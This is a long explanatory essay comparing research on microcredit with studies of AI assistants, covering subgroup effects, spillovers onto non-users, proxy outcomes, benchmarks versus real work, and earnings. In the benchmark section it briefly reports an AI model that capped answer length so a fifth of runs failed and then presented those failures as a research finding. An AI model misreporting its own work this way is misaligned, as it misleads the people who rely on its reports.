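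Otis and colleagues changed their account of why this happened. In their February 2024 draft, they proposed that weak performers brought the adviser harder problems. One owner asked why a beauty shop that once had the highest sales in the area now had nearly the lowest. Strong performers more often asked how to spend money on expansion. The researchers scored each question by how closely its wording resembled that of a business in trouble, and weak performers' questions scored somewhat higher.

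Weaker owners can gain less from AI overall than stronger ones, even when its effect on them is better on every kind of task, if they ask about hard problems more often. Suppose advice on easy problems adds 10 points for a weak owner and 5 for a strong one, while advice on hard problems subtracts 15 and 20. If the weak owner asks about hard problems 70 percent of the time and the strong owner 10 percent, the weak owner ends up 7.5 points worse off on average and the strong owner 2.5 points better off.

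But the evidence for this explanation in Kenya was thin, and the researchers later dropped it. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they conclude that the gap came from which pieces of advice the owners chose to carry out, not from the questions they asked or the advice they received. Each answer contained several suggestions, many of them costly to follow, and an owner with little spare cash can seriously harm the business by picking the wrong one. This fits the Egyptian result, where the same extra money helped careful owners and hurt rash ones. However, neither trial randomized the choices owners made, so the evidence for both explanations is weaker than the evidence for the gaps themselves.

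### Why novices gained in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found nearly the opposite pattern in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool suggested replies during chats with customers. Agents with the tool resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most experienced and skilled gained little. The company did not choose at random who got the tool first, so the comparison is weaker than the one in Kenya, but the gap between novices and experts is large. Otis and colleagues note that experiments on writing, coding and consulting tasks also found that weaker performers gained more.

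The difference in the work explains much of the contrast. The company had built its tool around the replies of its best agents, so experts had little to learn from it. A novice could send a suggested reply almost unchanged. A Kenyan shopkeeper who reads "advertise more" still has to decide whether the advice is good, find the money and do it. A weak shop may also have problems that no message can fix, such as a drought or a richer competitor, whereas a new support agent mostly lacks knowledge.

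The programmers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial already knew their projects deeply, which fits the customer-support pattern. So novices may gain most where the tool supplies knowledge they lack and can apply directly, while stronger users may gain most where they must judge and carry out what it suggests. That distinction rests on only two or three studies and was drawn after the results were known.

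The models in both studies are also long out of date. A better AI adviser might make fewer bad suggestions and so reduce the losses of people who choose badly. An adviser that carries out its own advice would leave a struggling owner fewer choices to make, but could also spend the owner's money faster. The Kenyan owners had about five minutes of training, and Otis and colleagues suggest that more training or a model with better instructions might reduce or reverse the harm. A trial of current assistants could test these predictions by repeating the same split.

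### When to believe a subgroup result

Researchers can divide a sample in many ways, such as by sex, age, schooling or income. If an assistant has no effect on anyone and a team tests 20 unrelated subgroups at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The simplest protection is to name the groups publicly before seeing any results. Otis and colleagues registered three splits in advance, by business performance, earlier use of ChatGPT and gender, but did not adjust for testing three. If the assistant had affected strong and weak performers equally, the chance of seeing a gap as large as the one they found would have been 1.3 percent. Multiplying by three to adjust gives 3.9 percent, just under the 5 percent threshold. They found no differences by earlier ChatGPT use or gender.

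Researchers who, like those in Egypt, don't know in advance which traits matter can use a computer to search for them, provided they test the results on people whose data wasn't used in the search. Lacoste applied similar methods to five of the microcredit trials. In those with high take-up, the people with the highest predicted gains did much better than average. He warns that such gains partly reflect luck, since a group selected for doing well will include people who happened to have a good year.

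Comparing groups also requires testing the gap between them. A significant result in only one group does not show that a tool works for that group and not the other, because the difference between "significant" and "not significant" may itself be chance. In METR's second experiment, for example, returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and newcomers took 4 percent less. The published intervals imply standard errors of roughly 12 and 6 points, so the 14-point gap has a standard error of more than 13 points and is little evidence that the groups differ. Shrinkage would pull both estimates to about 7 percent, close to the 6 percent that a later reanalysis found for the whole sample.

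Most uplift studies are too small to reveal much about subgroups. A study of median size can detect an average effect of about half a standard deviation, so the effects on two halves of its sample would have to differ by more than one standard deviation for the study to detect the difference. A team that wants to know who loses from an assistant has to plan for that, either by using a much larger sample or by measuring people's performance several times beforehand, as the Kenyan team did, to reduce the unexplained variation in later results.

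Even a well-made subgroup finding needs repeating somewhere else. The Indian result for existing businesses lasted six years in Hyderabad but did not predict what happened in several other countries. The Kenyan finding comes from one country and one recruiting method, and the customer-support finding from one company. A repeat could also test the explanation, which neither study did. For example, a randomly chosen half of the owners with an adviser could get help in choosing among its suggestions. If some owners gain and others lose because of how well they choose, the weak performers who get that help should stop losing money.

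## What happens to people who do not use it?

When one of the stronger Kenyan businesses earned more with an AI adviser, some of its extra customers may have spent money they would otherwise have kept, while others may have left a stall across the road whose owner had no adviser and took no part in the trial. The researchers surveyed only the owners who had signed up, so they could not have seen that owner's loss. Economists call an effect on someone who did not receive the thing being studied a spillover. Spillovers can also be benefits, as when a borrower hires a neighbour.

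### Why a comparison with neighbours goes wrong

Suppose a town has ten tailors who each earn $100 a week, and people there will not buy more clothes however good the tailors are. A researcher picks five tailors at random and gives them something useful, such as a loan or an AI assistant. The five win customers from the others and now earn $110 each, while the others earn $90. The researcher compares the two groups and reports a gain of $20 per tailor, but the five gained only $10 each, the others lost $10 each, and the ten together earn what they did before. The comparison counts each order that moved between the groups twice, because the move raised one group's earnings and lowered the other's.

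Helpful spillovers instead make the measured gain too small. If the other five tailors copy what they see and earn $105, the researcher reports a gain of $5 when the true gain is $10. Control group contamination is one example of this.

Random assignment is no protection, because the control group shows what would have happened without the loans only if the loans leave it alone.

Randomizing whole places, as in Hyderabad, solves part of the problem. If every tailor in some towns gets the help and no tailor in other towns does, comparing the towns gives the right total, which here is zero. But a total of zero could mean either that the help is useless or that it benefits each tailor who has it and harms each who doesn't. The difference matters to a tailor deciding whether to accept the help.

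A two-stage design can tell the two apart. Researchers first draw lots to decide what share of each market gets the offer, for example none, half or most. Then they draw lots within each market to decide who gets it. People without the offer in a half-offered market can now be compared with people in markets where nobody got one. Neither group got the offer and chance formed both, so a gap between them larger than luck would produce is the spillover. In its simplest form the analysis is one regression:

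outcome = constant + β × (1 if offered, 0 if not) + δ × (share of competitors offered) + error

The direct effect, β, is the gain from having the offer while the number of competitors who have it stays fixed. The indirect effect, δ, is the change for everyone, with or without the offer, as the share of competitors who have it goes from none to all. For the tailors, β is $20 and δ is −$20. If half the tailors in town get the help, each of them gains $20 − 0.5 × $20 = $10, and each of the others loses $10. If all of them get it, each gains β + δ = $0.

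So the $20 is what the help would be worth to a tailor who was the only one to have it. Multiplying it by the number of tailors gives a misleading estimate of the benefit to the town.

### Competitors and customers

Cai and Szeidl (2022), in *Indirect Effects of Access to Finance*, ran a two-stage trial of business loans with a large bank in Jiangxi, a province in southeastern China. The city they chose has 78 official markets, which are like malls or bazaars that each specialize in one kind of goods, such as furniture or building materials. The average market had about 82 firms, with around 17 in each narrower line of business, so most firms had close rivals.

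These loans were much larger than microloans, averaging about $47,000, more than 200 times a first loan from Spandana. The average firm had nine employees. Like Spandana, the bank asked for no collateral. In 2013 the researchers chose 37 markets where loan officers would visit 80 percent of firms every month for a year to explain the loan and help with the forms. In 10 other markets the officers visited half the firms, and in 31 they visited none. The team surveyed 3,173 firms before the visits began and again two and three years later.

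Because they had surveyed the same firms before and after, they could use a regression that compares each firm with its own past:

log sales = β × (after × offered) + δ × (after × share of competitors offered) + κ × after + firm effect + error

The firm effect absorbs anything permanent about a firm, such as a good location, and κ absorbs growth common to all firms. Cai and Szeidl estimated β at 9.9 log points (standard error 3.5) and δ at −8.6 (standard error 4.1). At this size, a log point is close to 1 percent. Together, the estimates imply the following changes in sales relative to firms in markets with no visits.

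| Share of competitors offered the loan | Firms with the offer | Firms without it | All firms, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | +9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Half | +5.6% | −4.3% | +0.7% |
| 80 percent | +3.0% | −6.9% | +1.0% |
| All | +1.3% | | +1.3% |

A trial inside a single market would have found a gap of about 10 percent in any of the first three rows, and the researchers might have recommended the loans as a way to make the city's shops richer. Profits followed the same pattern. The loan offer raised a firm's yearly profit by about $20,000, while offering the loan to all its competitors lowered it by about $15,000. Average profits were $84,000 at the start.

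The table assumes that losses grow in a straight line with the share of firms offered the loan, but the evidence for that is thin. In the online appendix to Cai and Szeidl's 2024 article, firms without the offer lost an estimated 6.4 percent of sales in markets where half the firms were offered the loan and 6.6 percent in markets where 80 percent were. With standard errors of 3 and 4 points, these estimates are consistent with a straight line, but also with a loss that stops growing once half the competitors can borrow. The trial also can't show whether firms with the offer lost as much from their rivals' loans as firms without it.

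Firms also affected each other in ways other than competition. In the markets without visits, 3 percent of firms took the new loan. In the 80 percent markets, about 18 percent of the firms that no officer visited took one, and most of them had heard about it from other firms. They heard from nearby shops in other lines of business and from rivals further away, but not from rivals next door, who seem to have kept it to themselves. Nearby shops in other lines also brought in trade. In their 2023 slides, Cai and Szeidl estimate that a firm's sales were about 16 log points higher when all such neighbours had the offer than when none did, probably because customers who came to a renovated shop for tiles also looked at the paint next door.

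Customers benefited from the offer. Firms that received it were 24 percentage points more likely to renovate, and the increase in the likelihood of introducing a new product was nearly as large. Their prices were about 5 percent lower. In 2020 the researchers asked one random customer in each shop for ratings from 1 to 5, and overall satisfaction was more than 0.8 standard deviations higher in shops that had received the offer. Rivals' losses did not cancel these improvements, because a competitor that loses customers doesn't usually get worse at serving the ones who stay.

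Cai and Szeidl then converted these effects into a yearly return on the money lent. The borrower and the bank together earned 74 percent. Competitors' losses offset 56 points of that, leaving a return of 18 percent for businesses as a whole, which could easily be due to chance. Consumers gained 42 points, bringing the return to society to 60 percent.

The gain to consumers is the least certain part because nobody can observe it directly. The researchers inferred it from how much trade moved to the borrowers, using the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily shoppers switch to a shop that offers better value. A loan raised a borrower's sales by about 32 log points. The more readily shoppers switch, the smaller the improvement in value needed to attract that much trade, and the less each shopper gained. The formula divides the rise in sales by the elasticity minus one, so an elasticity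 of 6 implies that borrowers offered about 6 percent better value, and an elasticity of 4 implies more than 10 percent.

| Assumed elasticity | Return to borrower and bank | Loss to competitors | Gain to consumers | Return to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | −56 | +63 | 81% |
| 6 | 74% | −56 | +42 | 60% |
| 8 | 74% | −56 | +32 | 50% |

The row for 6 matches the working paper. The other two rows come from the appendix to the published article, which leaves the 74 percent and the loss to competitors unchanged. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 60 percent figure runs from 11 to 98 percent, so the return to society is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

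Cai and Szeidl's trial provides the best evidence in either field on what happens to people without the offer, because both of its stages were randomized. One weakness is that they registered it in May 2022, after the last survey, so no public plan committed them to particular outcomes in advance. In the abstract of their 2024 article, they base their argument on the directions of the effects, which are more certain than the percentages.

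The largest trials of AI in selling measured only the direct effect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomized experiments from 2023 and 2024 on one of the world's biggest cross-border shopping sites, each with between 30,000 and more than 13 million shoppers. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3 percent, compared with an automatic notice that no customer service was available. AI-refined searches and AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3 percent. Adding up the four applications with positive effects, Fang and colleagues estimate a gain of about $5 per shopper per year.

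It is much less clear whether these sales were taken from other sellers. The gains came from more people buying, not from larger orders, so the new buyers either spent money they would have kept or bought here instead of somewhere else. The chatbot covered only goods sold by the site itself, so some of its extra orders may have come at the expense of independent sellers on the same site. Another experiment randomized products instead of shoppers, giving some of them AI-written titles in Google advertisements. If a product with an AI-written title competes for a click with one without, a sale that moves between them is counted twice, once as a gain and once as a loss, as it was with the tailors.

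Fang and colleagues expect little spillover within their experiments, because they calculate that treated buyers made up less than 3 percent of the site's active shoppers. That is a good reason to trust the estimate for the shoppers who got the AI. It is also the reason the experiments can't show what happens once every shopper, or every rival site, has it. The researchers acknowledge that competition could offset the gains if the whole industry adopts the same tools. If AI in shops works as loans did in Jiangxi, the sellers' gains would mostly cancel out and shoppers would keep theirs. Returns and ratings did not get worse, which fits that outcome without establishing it. A site could test it by randomizing the share of sellers in each product category who get an AI tool, and then which sellers. (Two of the researchers consulted for the company during the project and a third worked there.)

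### Workers and neighbours

People who never borrow may still work for someone who does. In *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, Breza and Kinnan (2018) used the 2010 crackdown in Andhra Pradesh to study this in the rest of India. After the mass default there, lenders with many loans in the state ran short of money and cut back in other states, where borrowers were still repaying. Microlending across India fell by about a fifth, or more than $1 billion.

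Breza and Kinnan matched district-level loan records from 25 lenders to national household surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012. They compared districts outside Andhra Pradesh that had equal amounts of microcredit before the crisis, but whose lenders had either heavy or little exposure to the state. In districts whose lenders were heavily exposed, daily wages for casual labour, household earnings and consumption all fell. In their 2018 summary, Breza and Kinnan put the fall in rural wages at 5 to 9 percent. The poorest fifth of households, who depend most on casual work, were hurt most, whether or not they had ever had a microloan.

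Two mechanisms seem to have been at work. Families who could no longer borrow spent less in local shops, and businesses that could no longer borrow invested less and were less likely to employ anyone. Wages fell about half as much in farming as in other work, which fits the first mechanism because farmers depend less than barbers, for example, on selling to people nearby. Breza and Kinnan estimate a consumption multiplier of about 2.9, meaning that spending fell by much more than the amount no longer lent.

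The districts that lost credit were not chosen at random, so the study depends on the assumption that the two sets of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. Lending in them had done so before 2010. As a check, Breza and Kinnan tested for effects from made-up crises in other states and years, and found none. This makes the study a strong natural experiment, though slightly weaker evidence than a randomized trial. It measured the effect of a sudden withdrawal of credit, which might hurt more than a gradual arrival helps, because borrowers had made plans that relied on the next loan.

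The microcredit trials could also have missed an effect on wages. In Hyderabad, the neighbourhoods where Spandana lent and the control neighbourhoods shared a job market. If the loans had raised wages, they would have raised them in both, and the comparison would have missed the increase. Breza and Kinnan found no effect on wages or consumption in large cities, so the Hyderabad trial probably missed little. The rural trials may have missed more, wherever people from control villages looked for work in villages that had a lender. Trials also rarely move enough money in enough places to change wages.

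With AI, the corresponding fear is that employers who use assistants will hire fewer beginners, so that young people can lose openings without ever having used an assistant themselves. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for signs of this in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In the first version, from August 2025, they reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

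The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm at once, such as a general hiring freeze, and the pattern held when the researchers left out computer occupations. But it is weaker causal evidence than Breza and Kinnan's, because nothing like the crackdown hit some occupations and not others by chance. Interest rates rose in the same period, and technology firms were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The 13 percent is also a relative figure. If a graduate who can't find work as a programmer takes a less exposed job, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap again counts one person twice. The payroll records are good evidence that something has happened to young workers in these jobs, but only moderate evidence that AI caused it.

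People who do not borrow can also lose social ties, a loss that prices and wages don't measure. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, in *Changes in Social Network Structure*, mapped who knew, visited and borrowed from whom in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka before a microlender entered 43 of them. Social networks later shrank more in those 43 villages than in the others. Borrowers may no longer need to keep up ties with people who might lend to them, but ties between two households that were both unlikely to borrow were at least as likely to disappear as ties that involved likely borrowers.

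The lender did not choose its 43 villages at random, so these results alone could reflect differences between the villages. The pattern is much more credible because the researchers also found it in Hyderabad, where the neighbourhoods that got Spandana first were chosen at random. Four years after lending had reached every neighbourhood, households in the ones that got it first had fewer social relationships, even households that were unlikely to borrow.

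Their explanation is that people make and keep friends partly by being out where others are, so when borrowers put less effort into socializing, everyone else meets fewer people too. The households unlikely to take a microloan lost the most informal credit, and with it some of their protection against a bad month. The fall in informal loans had looked like a benefit among Spandana's borrowers, but for a family that would never join a lending group, it may have meant that a neighbour had stopped lending to them.

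Public question-and-answer sites depend on participation in much the same way. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions, and for years people who never posted found solutions there through search engines. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on the site fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

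Because the release was sudden and there were comparison sites, this is fairly good evidence that the release caused the fall. However, there were only a few comparison sites, and each had its own problems. Some people in Russia and China also got access, which would make the true fall larger than the estimate. It is harder to establish how much the fall harmed other people. A programmer who asks an assistant instead of posting publicly still gets an answer, and the site may lose only a question that someone had already asked. But the researchers found no sign that the missing posts were lower in quality, and nobody else can read an answer given in a private chat.

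### The people users deal with

An AI assistant can also affect people who have to deal with its users. Patients who consult a chatbot take its advice to their doctor, who may then treat other patients differently. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China.

The researchers used a two-stage design with doctors in place of markets. They first randomly divided the doctors into two groups. A random half of the first group's patients got access to a chatbot before their appointments, and none of the second group's patients did. The researchers could then compare patients with and without access who saw the same doctor. They could also compare patients without access across the two groups of doctors, and any difference there would have to come through the doctor.

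The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it discussed medicines, and it recommended tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a base of 87 percent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a base of 23 percent. Only 17 percent of those offered it used it, so the direct effects on users were about six times as large, at 27 and 16 points.

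Patients without access to the chatbot got the same treatment whether or not their doctor was also seeing patients who had it, and the differences between the two groups of doctors vanished as soon as the experiment ended. The randomization makes this a credible null result for the conditions of the trial. Half of a doctor's patients had access and 17 percent of those used it, so only about one visit in twelve involved the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to that rate of exposure. A doctor who hears the same objection to antibiotics from every second patient might change what she prescribes to all of them.

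The null result also does not cover every way one patient can affect another. The trial shows how doctors treated their patients, but patients also share laboratories and scanners. If most patients used the chatbot and it affected them as it did the 17 percent, demand for tests could rise by more than half, and people who had never consulted an AI would wait longer for a scan. Doctors reported that patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly and were easier to talk to, but followed advice less.

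In a negotiation, one person's use of AI can benefit the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. They traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap that the others could accept or decline. Each group played three games with different kinds of AI help. In one the AI recommended a proposal, in another it commented on the player's own, and in the third it could make the move as the player's delegate. At every turn, players decided privately whether to use the AI.

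People liked the recommendations best, and 44 percent preferred them, compared with 19 percent who preferred the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the total that groups earned. When players could edit the AI's proposals, they tended to turn them back into the cautious swaps that people make unaided, which created less value. Zhu and colleagues also report that delegates raised earnings by 21.6 percent for players who were not using AI. The delegate could profit only by proposing a swap that somebody else would accept, so better proposals helped both sides.

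The researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each group received, so the rise in group earnings is well founded. The figure for unassisted players is less secure because players decided when to delegate, and groups in which someone hands over control may differ from groups in which nobody does. The game also makes a good result more likely, because every swap needs a willing partner and players don't compete for a fixed pool of customers. In Jiangxi, too, people who traded with a borrower gained, while those who competed with one lost. A game with coloured chips can't show whether an AI that negotiates rents or salaries would find deals that suit both sides or just be better at pressuring the other side.

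Other people have to read what users produce, and reading has not become easier as quickly as writing has. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. If each paper needs three reviews, the extra 865 papers require about 2,600 more reviews, mostly from people who did not write the papers.

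This is the weakest evidence of a cause in the set. It compares one year's count with those of the two previous editions, without a comparison conference, and the committee changed its rules that same year. One change, a cap on submissions per author, should have lowered the total, which makes the rise more striking. The explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't distinguish papers that AI padded out from good papers that AI made possible, which also take reviewers' time but are worth it.

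## Which outcomes show a real benefit?

Anyone can count the papers that arrive at a conference, but the count reveals little about how much computer scientists have learned. Microlenders had the same difficulty with the number of loans they made. The result that people hope for, from a loan or from an AI assistant, lies at the end of a chain:

access → use → output → income → wellbeing

A woman can borrow only once a lender opens nearby. She may then buy stock and sell more, which may raise her family's income and help them eat better, worry less or keep a child in school for longer. With an AI assistant, the steps run from getting an account, to the work people do with it, to their pay and what that pay is worth to them. The early outcomes change within weeks and leave records, so researchers often measure one of them as a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for the outcome that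 matters. Stock bought and minutes saved are both proxies. A proxy is useful only if whatever changes it also changes the outcome it represents.

### How far the effects of loans reached

For seven microcredit trials, J-PAL marks each outcome with an arrow if the loans made a statistically significant difference at the 10 percent level, and a dash if they made no significant difference. The number of arrows in each row is as follows.

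| Outcome | Trials with a rise | Trials with no significant difference | Trials with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business costs (no data in one trial) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Business profit | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Household income | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Household spending | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Social wellbeing | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Business costs, near the start of the chain, changed in four of the six trials that measured them. The other four rows hold 28 results, and only six are significant: three rises and three falls. If the loans had changed nothing, chance would have produced about three significant results. This count is only a rough guide, because the arrows don't show the size of an effect and each row combines several measures.

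Losses elsewhere offset some of the gain. For example, Moroccan families with busier farms and shops did less paid work for others. A survey that measured only business profit would have missed this loss and shown a success.

A trial can find no clear effect on a later outcome, such as household spending, even when loans improved an earlier one, such as business profit, because the same gain is a smaller share of the later outcome. The average control household in Hyderabad made 745 rupees a month from business. If a lender had raised that by a fifth and nothing else had changed, the household would have had 149 rupees more, about 2 percent of the roughly 6,500 that a typical household spent. The trial could not have detected this, since its estimate for spending was consistent with anything from a 4 percent fall to a 5 percent rise. Researchers can measure the earlier outcomes precisely,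 but families care more about the later ones. Measuring the whole household budget at least shows when losses elsewhere offset a gain, as it did in Morocco.

### Fifty outcomes per trial

According to Bédécarrats and colleagues, the six microcredit papers published in 2015 tested an average of about 50 downstream effects each. The share of effects significant at the 10 percent level ranged from 6 to 39 percent across the papers.

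At the 10 percent significance level, a loan that does nothing will still appear to affect one outcome in ten on average, or about five in a paper with 50 outcomes. The paper in which 6 percent of outcomes were significant had about three such results, fewer than chance alone would usually produce. The paper with 39 percent had about twenty, which is hard to attribute to chance. But those twenty results aren't all independent evidence. Sales, expenses and profit rise and fall together, so one unusually prosperous set of households can make all of them significant at once.

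This matters most when somebody chooses which results to repeat. If a company surveys its staff on 50 questions after introducing an assistant, the results will almost certainly include something favorable enough for a press release, and probably something a critic could use.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 outcomes, a 5 percent level becomes 0.1 percent, and an estimated effect must reach about 3.3 standard errors instead of 2. To keep an 80 percent chance of detecting the same effect, the trial needs 2.2 times as many people. If the researchers name three key outcomes before they see the data and divide the significance level by three, they need only a third more people. They can still report the other 47 as hypotheses for later studies to test.

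Combining outcomes into an index, as the Hyderabad trial did with 16 social outcomes, also reduces the number of tests. But a gain in one part of the index can hide a loss in another.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from 2026, asks for more than the usual caution.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level for a new causal claim at 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5 percent. A study with 110 participants, the median for uplift studies, could then reliably detect only effects above about 0.7 standard deviations, up from about 0.5. It would need about 190 participants to detect effects of 0.5 standard deviations as reliably at the stricter level.

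Naming outcomes in advance doesn't ensure they are the right ones. A team can publicly commit to measuring minutes saved and still not learn whether anyone is better off. The same guidelines warn about outcomes that cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, and scores that AI raises by making an answer longer or more fluent.

### Benchmarks and real work

For AI, the chain has a link before access, because buyers choose an assistant partly by its scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and has also tested the leading models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the models jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100 percent would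 mean that Epoch could safely hand over the job. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Those two versions lead Epoch's index, but none of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. A buyer who looked only at the index would not have learned this.

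Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. Real jobs also require judgment. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models being tested.

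A score of 65 percent doesn't mean AI saves 65 percent of the work. Suppose a chart takes a designer four hours, and checking an AI draft takes her half an hour. If she can repair the draft in two hours, she saves an hour and a half. If she has to start again, she loses half an hour.

Epoch's test is limited to one employer, whose staff wrote the standard. Epoch also removed a basic charting task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing such tasks makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

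### More code and faster progress

Once people use an assistant, their output is the easiest thing to count. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on Anthropic's securities filing, the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the code contributions in September.

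Much of that code is meant to build better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

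Much of the gap between 45 and 2 could arise even if every line of code were useful, because writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it took half of an engineer's time in 2024, and AI has made it 45 times as fast while the rest of the job takes as long as before:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 45) = 1.96

The match with METR's estimate is a coincidence, because the half is only an illustration.

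The pace of model improvement also depends on computing power and research ideas. But the sum shows how an enormous gain on one step can produce a modest gain overall.

METR notes that people with AI take on tasks that were not worth doing before, so some of the extra code they write is probably worth less than the old code. Measuring only speed can also miss gains when AI makes more valuable work possible. In the 718 firms whose records Chen and Stratton studied, only part of the gain in coding productivity led to more software.

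METR's estimate is a proxy, because it relies largely on benchmark scores, and METR calls their link to wider real-world ability uncertain. The choice of models also matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump, while Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

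### Practice and exams

Students can produce more with an assistant while learning less. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups. One group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Another used a tutor version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to write instead of the full answer. The control group had only their books and notes.

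| Kind of practice | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked. Students using the plain chatbot had often asked it for the answer. They also did not notice that they had learned less, so a survey would not have revealed the problem.

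Because the trial was randomized, it is good evidence that practice scores can rise even when AI assistance harms learning. The size of the harm may differ elsewhere, since the trial took place in one school with a model that is now old and often made mistakes. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores, which should also caution its supporters.

An exam without the assistant is the right test for a student who is supposed to be learning a skill. It matters less for an accountant who will always have the assistant at work, unless she needs the skill to notice its mistakes. So the same rise in output can benefit the accountant but leave the student worse off if he learns less.

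### Pay and the wider economy

The most informative evidence on earnings comes from Denmark, where government registers record what every worker earns. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, first released in 2025 and since revised) links those registers to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. It compares changes in pay and hours between workers who did and did not take up chatbots. It also compares workplaces that did and did not encourage their use.

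Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 percent. They would have detected an effect on earnings if all the reported time savings had turned into higher pay, but might have missed it if only half had.

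This evidence is weaker than a trial's because workers chose whether to use chatbots and employers chose whether to encourage them, though the registers avoid the errors people make when they report their own income. The data end in 2024, before assistants could carry out long tasks alone. Flat pay also doesn't prove that nobody gained, because the time saved may have gone to employers as extra work, to customers as better service, or to workers as a lighter workload. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots had created new tasks, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used one for their homework, and these used up some of the time saved.

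The usual measure for a whole country is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They suggest one reason is that work that meets 65 percent of a standard still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes. Building data centres can raise GDP before anyone gains from the assistants that run in them, because GDP counts investment as production. But GDP subtracts imports, so $100 spent on foreign chips adds nothing by itself.

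The construction boom is a cost that investors pay in the hope of later gains in productivity. It is not itself a benefit of AI assistants, just as Spandana's new branches were not themselves a benefit to its borrowers. GDP can also miss a benefit entirely, because it values goods at what people pay for them, and many people use an assistant for free.

### Does continued use prove a benefit?

Poor families kept borrowing at 24 percent a year in Hyderabad and around 100 percent in Mexico, even though the later links in the chain show so little benefit. They know their own needs better than a survey team does, and the team may not have measured what they value.

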